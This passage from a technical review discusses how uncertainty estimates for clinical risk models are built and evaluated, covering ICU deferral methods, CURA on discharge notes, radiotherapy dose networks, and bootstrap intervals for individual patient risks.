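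In the example, this can happen even though the model gets no better at recognizing illness. As with the glucose models trained to emphasize low readings, a weight of w turns a true risk p into wp/(wp + 1 − p). If w is the ratio of healthy to ill patients, here 930/70 or about 13.3, risks of 2%, 8% and 40% become 21%, 54% and 90%. The order of the risks is the same, but the middle group now has the highest entropy. Deferring those 200 patients gives an AUROC of 0.83 for the rest, whereas deferring the 200 most uncertain patients under the original risks gives 0.62.

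Upweighting has therefore moved the point of greatest uncertainty from a true risk of 50% to a true risk of 7%, the average for all patients. It has also raised the average predicted risk from 7% to 35%, so a doctor could no longer present the number to a patient as their actual risk. The published calibration error may understate this overestimation because it compares confidence with accuracy, which can miss predicted risks that are too high for everyone.

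A hospital could get the same benefit and keep the calibrated probabilities by defining uncertainty as closeness to the risk at which doctors would act, such as 7%, rather than to 50%. The emergency department system described earlier works much like this. It sends sepsis scores just below the alarm threshold for further review.

The clinical gain may also be smaller than the selective AUROC suggests. In the example, the upweighted model defers the 200 patients in the middle group and predicts that the 100 in the top group have the condition. If clinicians examine both groups, they see 300 patients and miss 14 ill ones. The original model gives the same result when it defers 30% of patients.

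With 25 conditions, the number of deferrals could also become a problem. If each condition had its own rule and deferred 10% of patients independently of the others, 93% of patients would have at least one deferred prediction. Uncertain predictions probably cluster in the same patients, so the real share would be lower, but the total workload is hard to judge from figures for one condition at a time.

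### MedCertAIn: uncertainty learned from damaged inputs

The same three researchers also tried to improve the uncertainty estimates themselves. *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout, 2026) presents MedCertAIn, a method for training a model to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. The study uses the MedFuse network and data from 6,215 patient stays at the same hospital, with 1,242 of those stays in the test set.

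MedCertAIn is a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution for each of its weights instead of a single value. To make a prediction, the software draws several sets of weights and averages the results. Training has an additional goal: predictions should be uncertain for a special set of 5,347 inputs that ought to be hard to interpret. The researchers built this set without using outcomes or asking experts to label difficult cases:

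- They made damaged copies of the 4,485 training examples. For the records, they removed the beginning, added random noise and reversed the order of time. For the X-rays, they used changes such as cropping, flipping, blurring and inverting.
- They added 862 real examples in which the record and the X-ray seemed to conflict. A separate network, trained to match records with X-rays, had converted both into lists of numbers, and these examples had unusually dissimilar lists.

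The table compares the complete method with other sources of uncertainty and with versions that used only one kind of difficult input.

| Model | AUROC | Selective AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MedFuse | 0.819 | 0.659 |
| MedFuse with temperature scaling | 0.820 | 0.657 |
| Ensemble | 0.819 | 0.657 |
| Dropout sampling | 0.822 | 0.681 |
| Bayesian network without difficult inputs | 0.820 | 0.711 |
| Bayesian network with conflicting inputs | 0.821 | 0.749 |
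| Bayesian network with damaged inputs | 0.832 | 0.841 |
| MedCertAIn (both kinds) | 0.835 | 0.857 |

MedCertAIn is the clearest success among these models, since its selective AUROC is 0.198 higher than MedFuse's and higher than its own ordinary AUROC. Almost all the improvement over the plain Bayesian network came from the damaged inputs. Adding the conflicting inputs raised selective AUROC by only 0.016, and Lechuga López and colleagues call the gains from these inputs modest.

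It is less clear why the method works. The network may have learned to recognize unreliable data, or it may have learned to predict higher risks in general. Maximum uncertainty means a predicted risk of 0.5, well above the usual risk of death, and the damaged set includes a copy of every training example. Pulling all these copies toward 0.5 could also raise the predictions for real patients, much as upweighting would. The five main comparison methods do not include upweighting, so the results can't separate these explanations. An upweighted MedFuse, or one that deferred patients whose predicted risk was close to a lower threshold, would have been a useful comparison.

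The benefit also differed between groups of patients and types of data:

| Patients or data | MedCertAIn, AUROC | MedCertAIn, selective AUROC | MedFuse, selective AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–45 | 0.824 | 0.723 | 0.559 |
| Ages 45–60 | 0.811 | 0.730 | 0.554 |
| Over 60 | 0.832 | 0.863 | 0.631 |
| Records only | 0.825 | 0.807 | 0.670 |
| X-rays only | 0.632 | 0.567 | 0.569 |

For patients under 60, deferral still worsened the ranking of the remaining patients, but much less than with MedFuse. With X-rays alone, the method did not improve selective AUROC.

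Selective AUROC in this study is an average over deferral rates from 0% to 99%. At 99%, only about 12 of the 1,242 test patients remain, and AUROC can't be calculated if none of them died. No hospital would use a model that passed nearly every patient to clinicians, so results at 10% or 20% would be more relevant than the average. Lechuga López and colleagues note that the deferral threshold in practice would depend on the acceptable risk and on how many cases staff can review. They also report that better selective prediction did not always come with better calibration, and that other hospitals still need to test the method.

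### CURA: uncertainty aligned with errors

In *CURA*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict risk from written notes instead of measurements and images. They further trained three medical language models on hospital discharge summaries and tested them on five outcomes, including death within 7 or 30 days after discharge. The data come from the same Boston hospital but are not limited to intensive care. The two death prediction tasks have about 323,000 hospital stays, and the others have about 142,000.

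CURA converts each note into a list of numbers and passes it to 32 small networks, whose average is the predicted risk. Besides the usual loss for wrong predictions, training has two extra terms. One compares uncertainty with error for each patient:

individual loss = −(1 − a) ln u − a ln(1 − u)

Here a is the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, and u is the entropy of the predicted risk on a scale from 0 to 1. If a patient dies, the loss is 1.20 for a predicted risk of 5% and 0.73 for a predicted risk of 30%. If the patient survives, the loss is 0.38 at 5% and 1.53 at 30%.

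The other term compares each patient with the 100 or 200 patients whose notes are most similar. It pulls the predicted risk toward the share of those patients who had the event, and pulls harder when their outcomes were mixed. For example, if 30 of 200 similar patients died, the term pulls the predicted risk of death toward 15%.

CURA improved the Brier score in all five tasks. The table shows the results for BioGPT, the language model in the main experiments. It also shows the score for a forecast that gives every patient the average risk.

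| Outcome | Share of patients | Ordinary training | CURA | Average risk for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 7 days of discharge | 0.88% | 0.032 | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| Death within 30 days of discharge | 2.87% | 0.064 | 0.038 | 0.028 |
| Death in hospital | 1.71% | 0.044 | 0.029 | 0.017 |
| Intensive care for more than a day | 2.50% | 0.105 | 0.085 | 0.024 |
| Discharge within 12 hours | 0.74% | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.007 |

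The last column, calculated from the event rates, is lower than CURA's score in every row. CURA ranks patients far better than a constant forecast could, with an AUROC of 0.892 for death within 7 days, so its probabilities must be badly scaled. A likely cause is that ordinary training in this study, like the upweighting described above, inflates the risks by giving extra weight to the rarer outcome. CURA's individual loss has no such weights and probably removes part of the inflation. In line with this explanation, doubling the strength of that loss lowered the Brier score for 7-day mortality further, from 0.015 to 0.012.

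Simple recalibration on held-out data might therefore have worked as well as CURA or better. Wang and colleagues compared CURA with dropout sampling and ensembles, neither of which corrects inflated risks, but not with temperature scaling or any other recalibration method.

### Counting false reassurance

Wang and colleagues also measured the kind of mistake that remained after deferral in the example with three groups, where ill patients received a confidently low risk. Their false reassurance rate is

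patients who had the event, with uncertainty and predicted risk both below 0.1 / all patients who had the event

CURA had the lowest rate in four of the five tasks. In the fifth, predicting death in hospital, dropout sampling was slightly better. The results were similar with thresholds of 0.05 and 0.15.

The false reassurance rate addresses the right danger, but a model can do well on it simply by predicting higher risks. An uncertainty below 0.1 requires a predicted risk below about 1.3% or above 98.7%, and the limit on predicted risk excludes the high values. The rate is therefore the share of affected patients with a predicted risk below about 1.3%. For death within 7 days, predicting the true average of 0.88% for every patient would give a false reassurance rate of 100%. Predicting 5% for everyone would give a rate of zero, although that forecast is nearly six times too high and no more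 useful for choosing whom to review. The rate is meaningful only together with the number of healthy patients who also do not receive a reassuring forecast.

A second test avoids this problem. The researchers sorted patients by uncertainty and let the model handle a growing share of them, starting with the least uncertain. They then counted the deaths within 7 days per 1,000 patients the model handled. Over most of the range, CURA missed fewer deaths than the other methods for the same share of patients. This result depends only on the order of the patients, so raising every risk while keeping all of them below 0.5 would not change it.

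However, the researchers ran this test on the task and language model with the largest calibration gains. CURA also improved the ranking of patients in this case, raising AUROC from 0.852 to 0.892. With BioClinicalBERT, another of the three language models, AUROC for the same outcome stayed at 0.863, so the reduction in missed deaths might be smaller.

In the same analysis, the share of patients who died rose with uncertainty for every method, and most strongly for CURA. Wang and colleagues consider this desirable because it sends the patients at highest risk to a doctor. Lechuga López and colleagues treat largely the same pattern as a failure because the remaining patients are hard to rank. Wang and colleagues' view seems more useful for a hospital that wants to find patients who can safely go without review. But uncertainty in that case mostly measures risk, and a simple cutoff on the predicted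 risk would select nearly the same patients.

Two of the five tasks also have little practical value as forecasts, because by the time a discharge summary exists, the hospital already knows whether the patient stayed less than 12 hours or spent more than a day in intensive care.

### Confidence from general language models

A general-purpose language model can output its confidence as text, such as "80% sure." CURA does not use such statements. Wang and colleagues note that researchers have mostly studied stated confidence in question answering and reasoning, and that its calibration in classification tasks remains largely unexplored. Testing it would require checking whether it is calibrated and whether it tracks error, as with any other measure of uncertainty.

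Confidence can also come from agreement between several answers. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to predict which epilepsy drugs doctors in Uganda would prescribe to children. Its system, MANANA, shows a language model the notes of 50 patients, compares the model's suggestions with the actual prescriptions, and turns repeated mistakes into written instructions. This produces a series of prompts, each with a different version of the instructions.

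For a new patient, the researchers use the five prompts that did best on validation patients. Each prompt produces a ranked list of three drug combinations, which receive 0.85, 0.11 and 0.04 points. The confidence in a combination is its average points across the five lists, with more weight for better prompts. With equal weights, a combination that comes first in all five lists has a confidence of 0.85. If it comes first in three lists, second in one and is missing from the other, its confidence is 0.53.

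Averaging over prompts made the first suggestion match the doctor's prescription more often, in 70% of visits rather than 66% for one group of patients and in 75% rather than 73% for another. Suggestions were also better when confidence was higher. Rajesh and colleagues report 95% precision for the most confident half of cases and 99% for the most confident quarter, with the rest going to a specialist.

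This is good evidence that more agreement between prompts goes with less error, if "error" means disagreement with the doctor. It does not show whether the children had fewer seizures. The confidence scores may also be poorly calibrated. This scoring can't give a single combination a confidence above 0.85, so if the 99% refers to first suggestions, the stated confidence was much too low for the most confident quarter.

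Agreement can also mislead when all the answers share a mistake. Neurologists who reviewed the language model's reasoning before it had learned from local cases found that its errors reflected Western prescribing habits that did not fit practice in Uganda. All five prompts run on the same model, so if the instructions have not corrected such a habit, the prompts could agree on the wrong drug and the system would not defer the case.

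## Radiotherapy: predicted dose, tumor control and side effects

Radiotherapy planners calculate how much radiation a beam will deposit at each point of the body, and doctors estimate whether the whole treatment will control the tumor or harm healthy tissue. Two studies from 2026 tested uncertainty estimates for these forecasts. For dose, recalibration brought σ close to the typical size of the errors, and parts of the treatment with larger σ had larger errors. For outcomes, the more certain predictions were usually more accurate. Much of that pattern follows from the predicted risks alone, as in intensive care, and one of the test groups was too small to support firm conclusions.

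### Calculating dose with a neural network

A treatment machine irradiates a tumor with a series of differently shaped beams, called segments. The reference method for calculating their dose is Monte Carlo simulation, which follows millions of particles through a scan of the patient. In *Development and comprehensive clinical validation of a deep neural network*, Schneider, Gutwein and colleagues (2025) trained a network to reproduce the simulated dose from the scan and the beam's shape. The network took about five seconds per segment, while a full simulation takes hours. Speed matters most when staff adjust a plan while the patient lies on the treatment table.

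They judged accuracy with the gamma criterion, which tolerates small shifts in position as well as small differences in dose. A point passes if the simulation has a nearby point for which

(distance / 3 mm)² + (dose difference / 3%)² ≤ 1

In the median segment, 97.1% of points passed, but in the worst only 55.5% did. If σ identified the segments with low pass rates, staff could simulate those and use the network for the rest.

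### Deep ensembles and mean-variance estimation

In the 2026 dose study, Schneider and colleagues compared three sources of σ. One was dropout sampling, with ten passes per segment.

The second was a deep ensemble, a group of networks that share a structure and training data but start from different random weights. In the original version, by Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, each network outputs a mean μ and a variance s², and the combined uncertainty is

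σ² = average of the s² values + variance of the μ values

Suppose two networks predict 1.9 and 2.1 Gy (gray, the unit of dose), with s of 0.3 and 0.4. The first term is 0.125 and the second, which measures the networks' disagreement, is 0.01, so σ is 0.37. With the disagreement alone, σ would be 0.1. Schneider and colleagues used only the disagreement among six networks, which predicted a dose but no variance. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had found that this simpler form worked less well than a learned variance in a small artificial example.

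The third source, mean-variance estimation, predicts the variance directly. Schneider and colleagues took the best of their six networks, froze its weights and trained one additional output for the variance. Such an output is normally trained by minimizing the negative log likelihood, which, for a fixed dose estimate, is lowest when the predicted variance s² equals the expected squared error for the given input. This σ is therefore fitted to errors, whereas the other two measure disagreement between predictions. It also adds almost nothing to the computing time, which rises about sixfold for the ensemble and tenfold for dropout.

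### Recalibration by isotonic regression

Schneider and colleagues recalibrated each σ as follows:

1. They set aside 383 segments from ten patients who were in neither the training data nor the test data.
2. They pooled all points that received more than 1% of their segment's maximum dose, and sorted them by σ into 100 bins of equal size.
3. In each bin, they calculated the mean σ and the root mean squared error (RMSE).
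4. They fitted a curve from σ to RMSE that may rise or stay level but never fall. This is isotonic regression.
5. They replaced every σ in the test data with the curve's value.

Suppose five bins have mean σ values of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and RMSEs of 3, 6, 5, 8 and 12. The second and third RMSEs are in the wrong order, so the method averages them, and the new σ values are 3, 5.5, 5.5, 8 and 12.

The table shows the expected normalized calibration error (ENCE) on the 45 test patients, with 95% intervals.

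| Method | ENCE before | ENCE after |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout sampling | 6.57 (5.98–7.12) | 0.14 (0.09–0.20) |
| Deep ensemble | 2.37 (2.04–2.70) | 0.10 (0.08–0.18) |
| Mean-variance estimation | 0.42 (0.39–0.45) | 0.05 (0.03–0.09) |

ENCE can exceed 1 only if σ is too small. Before recalibration, the errors were on average about 7.6 times σ for dropout and 3.4 times σ for the ensemble. If the ensemble's ratio held everywhere, differences between the six networks would explain only about 1.5% of the squared error of their average. The rest would be error that all six share, which their disagreement cannot measure.

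The learned variance was much better calibrated to begin with. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019) explain in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* that even a learned σ tends to be too small, because a network learns its variance from errors on training data, which are smaller than its errors on new cases.

To compute the intervals in the table, Schneider and colleagues resampled the test patients 1,000 times with replacement, keeping each patient's points together, which accounts for the similarity of points within a patient. However, they kept the recalibration curve fixed, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty from fitting it on only ten people.

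### What isotonic regression cannot repair

An isotonic curve can change the size of σ values or make them equal, but it can't reverse their order, so it can't correct a wrong ranking. In set C of the earlier ten forecasts, for example, the RMSE was 25.1 in the low-σ bin and 5.9 in the high-σ bin, so the isotonic fit would give every forecast a σ of 15.5. ENCE would improve from 0.98 to 0.18 and coverage at two σ from 80% to 90%, but σ would no longer distinguish between the forecasts.

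A low ENCE after isotonic regression is therefore weak evidence that σ is informative. Levi and colleagues preferred to multiply every σ by one factor, partly because isotonic regression is more likely to overfit the recalibration data. When they gave a model random σ values, ENCE stayed high after this scaling, which revealed that σ was uninformative. They also recommend reporting how much σ varies, which ENCE does not show. Schneider and colleagues do not report this variation, but their plots show the recalibrated σ rising with the error over a wide range, which could not happen if σ carried no information about individual points.

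Recalibration is guaranteed to preserve the order of σ for single points, but not for segment means. Suppose one segment has two points with σ of 1 and 9, and another has two points that both have σ of 4. The first segment has the higher mean σ, 5 compared with 4. If the recalibration curve maps 1, 4 and 9 to 1, 5 and 6, the second segment has the higher mean, 5 compared with 3.5. Recalibration can therefore change which segments look most uncertain, and the new ranking may be better or worse.

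### Flagging segments for a full simulation

The segment-level correlation between σ and error reported earlier (0.64 to 0.76) is probably due in part to differences between tumor sites. Average error was smallest for prostate cancer (0.11) and largest for head and neck cancer (0.19), and σ from dropout and mean-variance estimation followed the same pattern. A σ that depended only on tumor site would also correlate positively with error, but staff could not use it to decide which of a patient's segments to check.

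A segment's mean σ was less closely related to the share of its points that passed the gamma criterion (ρ between −0.38 and −0.44). One reason is that dose changes steeply at the edge of a beam, so a 1 mm shift there causes a large dose error. σ was high at these edges, but the gamma criterion allows a shift that small.

Schneider and colleagues then tested σ as a filter. They counted a segment as a failure if fewer than 95% of its points passed. On one group of patients, they chose the threshold that left 10% failures among accepted segments, and they applied it to a separate group:

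| Method | Segments accepted | Failures among accepted | Failures among flagged | Share of all failures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout sampling | 45% | 7.2% | 19% | 77% |
| Mean-variance estimation | 60% | 7.5% | 22% | 66% |
| Deep ensemble | 77% | 9.1% | 30% | 49% |

All three met the target, but it was not demanding. Based on the table, about 13 to 14% of segments would have failed without any filter. The ensemble accepted the most segments and missed half the failures.

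The methods differ less than they appear to, because their thresholds flagged different shares of segments. The ensemble and mean-variance estimation each caught 26 percentage points more of the failures than flagging the same share of segments at random would have, and dropout caught 22 points more.

A failed segment does not necessarily make the whole treatment dangerous. Patients in this dataset had about 50 segments each, and errors can partly cancel when the segment doses are added. In the 2025 study, 87.5% of points passed in the worst whole plan, a far higher share than in the worst segment.

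### Three measures of uncertainty about an outcome

MacRae, van der Hoek and colleagues (2026), in *An evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods and measures*, studied models for patients with head and neck cancer. The models use scans and clinical data to predict two side effects six months after treatment and two outcomes within two years. For the side effects, they also use the planned dose.

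| Outcome | Share of patients | Test patients | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty swallowing | 22% | 241 | 0.88 |
| Dry mouth | 42% | 241 | 0.72 |
| Death | 24% | 85 | 0.71 |
| Tumor not controlled in the head and neck | 25% | 85 | 0.58 |

Each patient received many predictions instead of one. These came from 50 dropout passes, from an ensemble of ten networks, or from test-time augmentation, which applies one network to 50 randomly altered copies of the patient's data, for example rotated or flipped scans. MacRae and colleagues summarized the predicted risks p in three ways:

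- entropy = H(average p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)
- variance = average of (p − average p)²
- mutual information = H(average p) − average of H(p)

Suppose all ten networks predict a risk of 0.5 for one patient, while for another patient five predict 0.1 and five predict 0.9. The average prediction is 0.5 for both patients, so both have the maximum entropy of 1. The variance is 0 for the first patient and 0.16 for the second, and the mutual information is 0 for the first and 0.53 for the second. Entropy measures total uncertainty, while variance and mutual information measure how much the networks disagree.

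*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) explains that many researchers treat mutual information as the epistemic part of the entropy and the average entropy of the individual predictions as the aleatoric part. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) objects that mutual information measures how much predictions diverge rather than ignorance.

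### Which combinations picked out wrong predictions

More certain predictions were more often correct in 31 of the 36 combinations of three methods, three uncertainty measures and four outcomes. Four of the five exceptions occurred with test-time augmentation, for variance and mutual information on both side effects. The fifth occurred with dropout, for mutual information on dry mouth. Ensembles gave the best match between certainty and accuracy.

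Sparsification gave similar results. MacRae and colleagues removed the most uncertain patients one by one until half were left. With dropout and ensembles, accuracy was higher in the remaining half for all four outcomes. For swallowing difficulty, it rose from about 80% to over 90%. Test-time augmentation also worked for the two-year outcomes but gave mixed results for side effects. This may be because of its random changes, since adding noise can imitate a real scanner but makes little sense for a planned dose.

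The gain for swallowing difficulty is less impressive than it sounds. Predicting "no difficulty" for everyone would already be right for about 78% of patients. If a model has an AUROC of 0.87 and its scores are normally distributed in both groups, only about 4% of the patients in the lower-risk half will have the problem. Predicting "no difficulty" for that half alone would therefore be about 96% accurate, without any measure of uncertainty. A fair test would compare ensembles and dropout with a measure of how close a single network's prediction is to 0.5. MacRae and colleagues did not make this comparison.

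They found mutual information the least stable measure and advise against it for these models. They suggest that subtracting two small entropies amplifies random noise. That may not be the main reason, because both entropies normally come from the same predictions, so much of the noise should cancel. A different explanation comes from how the measures depend on risk. If v is the variance of the log-odds across predictions and is small, then

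- variance ≈ [p(1 − p)]² v
- mutual information ≈ 0.72 p(1 − p) v

If v stays the same, lowering the risk from 0.5 to 0.1 divides variance by 7.7 but mutual information by only 2.8. Variance therefore depends more than mutual information does on how close the risk is to 0.5, where a yes-or-no prediction is most often wrong. Mutual information depends relatively more on v, which may be only weakly related to mistakes.

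Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as training data grow. In another experiment, MacRae and colleagues retrained the models on increasingly large training sets, but variance and mutual information, which measure disagreement, fell only for the dry-mouth ensemble. This result raises doubts about disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

The researchers point out two further limits of their study. All patients came from one hospital in Groningen. The researchers also rescaled variance and mutual information so that the lowest value among the test patients became 0 and the highest became 1. After rescaling, a model with variances from 0.0001 to 0.001 would have the same range as one with variances from 0.01 to 0.1, so the absolute sizes cannot be compared between models. A clinic also could not rescale a new patient's value this way, and MacRae and colleagues suggest choosing a cutoff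 on the original scale. The rescaling does not affect the sparsification results, which depend only on the order of the values.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Deep Learning for Prediction of Radiation-Induced Xerostomia*, tested a dry-mouth model at outside hospitals, on groups of 63 and 147 patients. Uncertainty was highest near a predicted risk of 0.5 and mostly aleatoric. The peak follows from their formula for aleatoric uncertainty, the average of p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 0.5. They measured epistemic uncertainty as a standard deviation, so the sizes of the two types of uncertainty are not directly comparable. Some reported aleatoric values, such as 0.672, exceed 0.25, the highest value the formula allows.

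### Millions of dose points or one outcome per patient

A 5 cm square beam that crosses 20 cm of tissue contains about 18,500 points on a 3 mm grid. If the 2,374 test segments in the dose study were all this size, they would contain about 44 million points. However, the segments came from 45 patients, and errors within a patient resemble one another. If any two of a patient's errors have a correlation of r, then n patients with very many points each provide about as much information about an average as n/r independent points. With r = 0.1, the 45 test patients provide about as much information as 450 independent points, and the ten recalibration patients about as much as 100.

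This many points can show in detail where in the body σ is large and how it relates to error in these patients, but they cannot establish small differences in calibration for patients in general. By the relation behind Pernot's square-root rule, a perfectly calibrated σ has an ENCE of about 0.56/√k when each bin holds k independent errors, which gives 0.08 for k = 45 and 0.03 for k = 450. The ENCE of 0.05 for mean-variance estimation may therefore be mostly noise, but the drop from 6.57 to 0.14 for dropout is far too large to be explained by noise.

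*A First Application of Split Conformal Prediction for Dose Prediction* (Brodeur, Charest and Archambault, 2026) adds intervals to networks that predict the dose a planner would choose for a patient with head and neck cancer. Conformal prediction requires exchangeable cases, which patients can be but points within a patient cannot. Each of 50 calibration patients therefore gets one score, the error that 90% of the patient's points do not exceed. The 46th smallest score sets the intervals, which should have a 90% probability of covering at least 90% of a new patient's points.

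Over 25 random splits, the intervals achieved the promised coverage for 90% of test patients on average. The standard deviation was 4 percentage points, about what one would expect with 50 test patients. Intervals in the target area were typically 17.9 Gy wide, for prescribed doses of up to 70 Gy. Calibrating the target area separately reduced the width to 8.6 Gy, as did scaling the intervals by an ensemble's σ. Doing both reduced it only to 8.1 Gy, so σ narrowed the target intervals mainly by distinguishing the target area from the rest of the body. Requiring the intervals to cover every point in the body widened those in the target area to 45.5 Gy.

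Outcome studies have the opposite problem, because each patient contributes an independent result, but there are few patients and each result is only a yes or a no. For swallowing difficulty, accuracy was 80% overall and 90% in the half of patients with more certain predictions, which implies about 70% in the other half. With 120 patients in each half, the standard error of that 20-point difference is about 5 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

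The two-year tests, with 85 patients, support much weaker conclusions. With about 42 patients in each half and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error of the difference in accuracy between the halves is about 9 percentage points, so a real difference of 10 points could easily be missed. MacRae and colleagues put at least 25 patients in each bin of their calibration plots, which allows only three bins here, and three unrelated values would rise in order one time in six. For tumor control, the 95% interval for the ordinary model's AUROC ran from 0.42 to 0.73, so the predictions themselves may be no better than chance.

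## Uncertainty intervals around one patient's risk

MacRae and colleagues measured how much their networks disagreed about a patient, but did not turn the disagreement into a range that a doctor could read next to the predicted risk. The CRASH calculator for brain injuries gives one. Researchers can't test these ranges directly and disagree about whether doctors and patients should see them.

### What the CRASH interval means

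For the 54-year-old described earlier, the CRASH model predicts a 0.59 risk of death or severe disability. The 95% interval, from 0.477 to 0.693, shows how much this estimate might have differed if the developers had used other patients. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted predictor values to get the log-odds and then converts these to a risk. This patient's log-odds are 0.36, and the interval extends about 0.45 to either side, which implies a standard error of 0.23. On the risk scale, the standard error is about 0.056.

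Steyerberg (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Patient-level Predictions*, describes a more intuitive way to express this, the effective sample size. It is the number of identical patients whose outcomes would give an equally precise estimate:

effective sample size = p(1 − p) / (standard error of the risk)²

For the CRASH patient this is 0.242/0.056², or about 77. The estimate is as precise as if the developers had found 77 patients exactly like this one and counted how many died or were severely disabled. With a million such patients the interval would be very narrow, but if the risk stayed at 0.59, 41 of every 100 would still avoid both outcomes.

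### How bootstrapping produces an interval

For a standard logistic regression, a formula gives the interval. Bootstrapping works for any kind of model. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, recommend these steps:

1. Draw patients at random from the original dataset, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some patients will appear several times and others not at all.
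2. Build a new model from this sample, repeating every step of the original development, including any selection of predictors.
3. Use the new model to estimate the risk of each original patient.
4. Repeat at least 200 times.

With 1,000 models, a patient has 1,000 estimates. Dropping the 25 lowest and the 25 highest leaves a 95% interval.

Riley and colleagues use a simulation designed by Riley and Collins to show how much the number of patients matters. The outcome depended on one predictor, but the models were also given ten that were pure noise. For each of six sample sizes from 50 to 5,000, the researchers drew 1,000 samples, built a model from each, and applied all the models to the same people. With 50 or 100 patients, the estimates for most individuals spanned nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. For one person with a true risk of about 0.5, models built on 100 patients gave estimates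 from 0.14 to 0.85. With 5,000 patients, estimates for a person with that risk still differed from the true value by up to about 0.1.

One of the sample sizes, 385, was the recommended minimum for this problem. It is the size needed to estimate the average risk to within 0.05, since 0.25 × (1.96/0.05)² is about 384.2. Individual estimates were still very unstable at this size, so a sample large enough to estimate the average risk can be far too small to estimate a single patient's risk.

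Ordinary performance measures can fail to show how unstable one patient's estimated risk is. In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) developed one model to predict death within 30 days of a heart attack using data from 40,830 patients, and another using a random 500 of them. The model from the smaller dataset had a slightly higher AUROC (0.82 compared with 0.80). But for a patient with an estimated risk of 0.2, its bootstrap estimates ranged from about 0 to 0.8, compared with 0.15 to 0.25 for the model from the full dataset. Although the full model's risk estimates were stable, it explained only 21% of the variation in who died.

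### Why one patient's outcome can't test the interval

One patient's outcome can't show that a predicted probability was wrong. An estimate of 0.5 differs from the outcome by 0.5 whether the patient lives or dies, and whether the true risk is 0.5 or 0.9.

It might seem possible to correlate interval width with the absolute error over many patients, as Tan and McBeth did with σ for glucose. The result would be misleading. If s is the standard error of the log-odds and the estimated risk p is correct, then

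- standard error of the risk ≈ p(1 − p)s
- expected absolute error = 2p(1 − p)

The standard error and the expected error are both largest at a risk of 0.5. With s = 0.23 for everyone, a patient at 0.5 has a standard error of 0.058 and an expected error of 0.5, while a patient at 0.1 has a standard error of 0.021 and an expected error of 0.18. The rank correlation between the two would be positive even though the model has the same amount of information about both patients. It would mostly measure how close the risks are to 0.5, much like the entropy used for deferral in intensive care.

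Comparing only patients with similar estimates would remove this effect, but chance in the outcome would still far outweigh error in the estimate. For the CRASH patient, chance contributes 0.242 to the expected squared error, while an estimate that is off by one standard error adds 0.003.

### What researchers can check instead

The most direct check on the estimates is to compare them with the actual risk in groups of patients. In an example from Riley and colleagues, a model estimated the risk of breast cancer recurrence within five years. Among patients with an estimated risk of 0.8, the 95% interval for the group's actual risk was 0.78 to 1.00. Among those with an estimated risk of 0.2, it was about 0.25 to 0.45, which suggests that the model underestimated their risk.

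These intervals apply to everyone with the same estimate, even if they differ in other ways, so opposite errors can cancel within the group, as they can for coverage. Researchers can examine smaller groups, but Steyerberg calls calibration for every combination of predictor values "usually utopic."

Bootstrapping checks whether the estimates are stable, but stable estimates can still be wrong. For example, a model that gives every patient a risk of 0.3 is perfectly stable. CRASH dates from 2008, and if treatment has improved since then, every model built from resamples of the original data will overestimate the risk.

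Researchers can test coverage directly only in simulations, where they set the true risks. Sadatsafavi and Riley (2026) ran 4,500 simulations in *Progression to the mean*. The 95% intervals covered the target risk 91.7% to 95.5% of the time on average, depending on the method and the amount of data. Coverage varied between simulations, with standard deviations of 6 to 13 percentage points, so a single model's intervals could cover the target risk much less often than the average.

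When a model lacked relevant predictors or included irrelevant ones, Sadatsafavi and Riley compared the interval with the best estimate that the same type of model could give with unlimited data, rather than with the person's simulated risk. This easier target is a fair test of uncertainty from sampling, but it leaves out uncertainty about whether the developers chose the right model.

Li and Engelhard (2026), in *Extending ROC Analysis to Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction with an Interval-Based AUC (iAUC)*, propose a test that needs only observed outcomes. It compares the intervals of pairs of patients, one who had the event and one who didn't. If the first patient's interval is 0.30–0.50 and the second's is 0.10–0.20, the ranking is confidently correct. If the positions are reversed, it is confidently incorrect, and if the intervals overlap, it is ambiguous. The test is useful for comparing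 models, but a confidently incorrect ranking does not prove that an interval was wrong, because even when risks are known exactly, some low-risk patients have the event and some high-risk patients don't.

### A biopsy decision that changes

Accounting for a model's uncertainty can also change the risk estimate. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 0.05 or more. The model's equation gives 0.051, so he should have the biopsy, but the mean of the bootstrap estimates is 0.047, which is below his threshold.

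Sadatsafavi and Riley explain why the mean matters. A threshold of 0.05 implies that the man would accept 19 unnecessary biopsies to find one cancer. Measured in unnecessary biopsies, the expected benefit at risk p is

19p − (1 − p) = 20p − 1

Among 1,000 men with a risk of 0.051, biopsies would find 51 cancers, enough to justify 969 unnecessary biopsies, and 949 would be unnecessary. With a risk of 0.047, the cancers found would justify only 893 unnecessary biopsies, but 953 would be unnecessary. The difference between these two numbers changes linearly with risk, so averaging it over all plausible risks gives the same answer as using the mean risk, and the width of the distribution makes no difference once the mean is known.

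Riley and colleagues consider the mean more accurate than the equation's result, but the direction of the change is odd. In Sadatsafavi and Riley's method, uncertainty is symmetric on the log-odds scale, which pulls the mean toward 0.5 and so raises low risks. For their example patient, Sam, who has had a heart attack, including uncertainty raises the risk of death from 0.032 to 0.036 with one version of the method. If the biopsy patient's distribution had roughly the same spread but a median of 0.051, its mean would be about 0.056, and he would have the biopsy.

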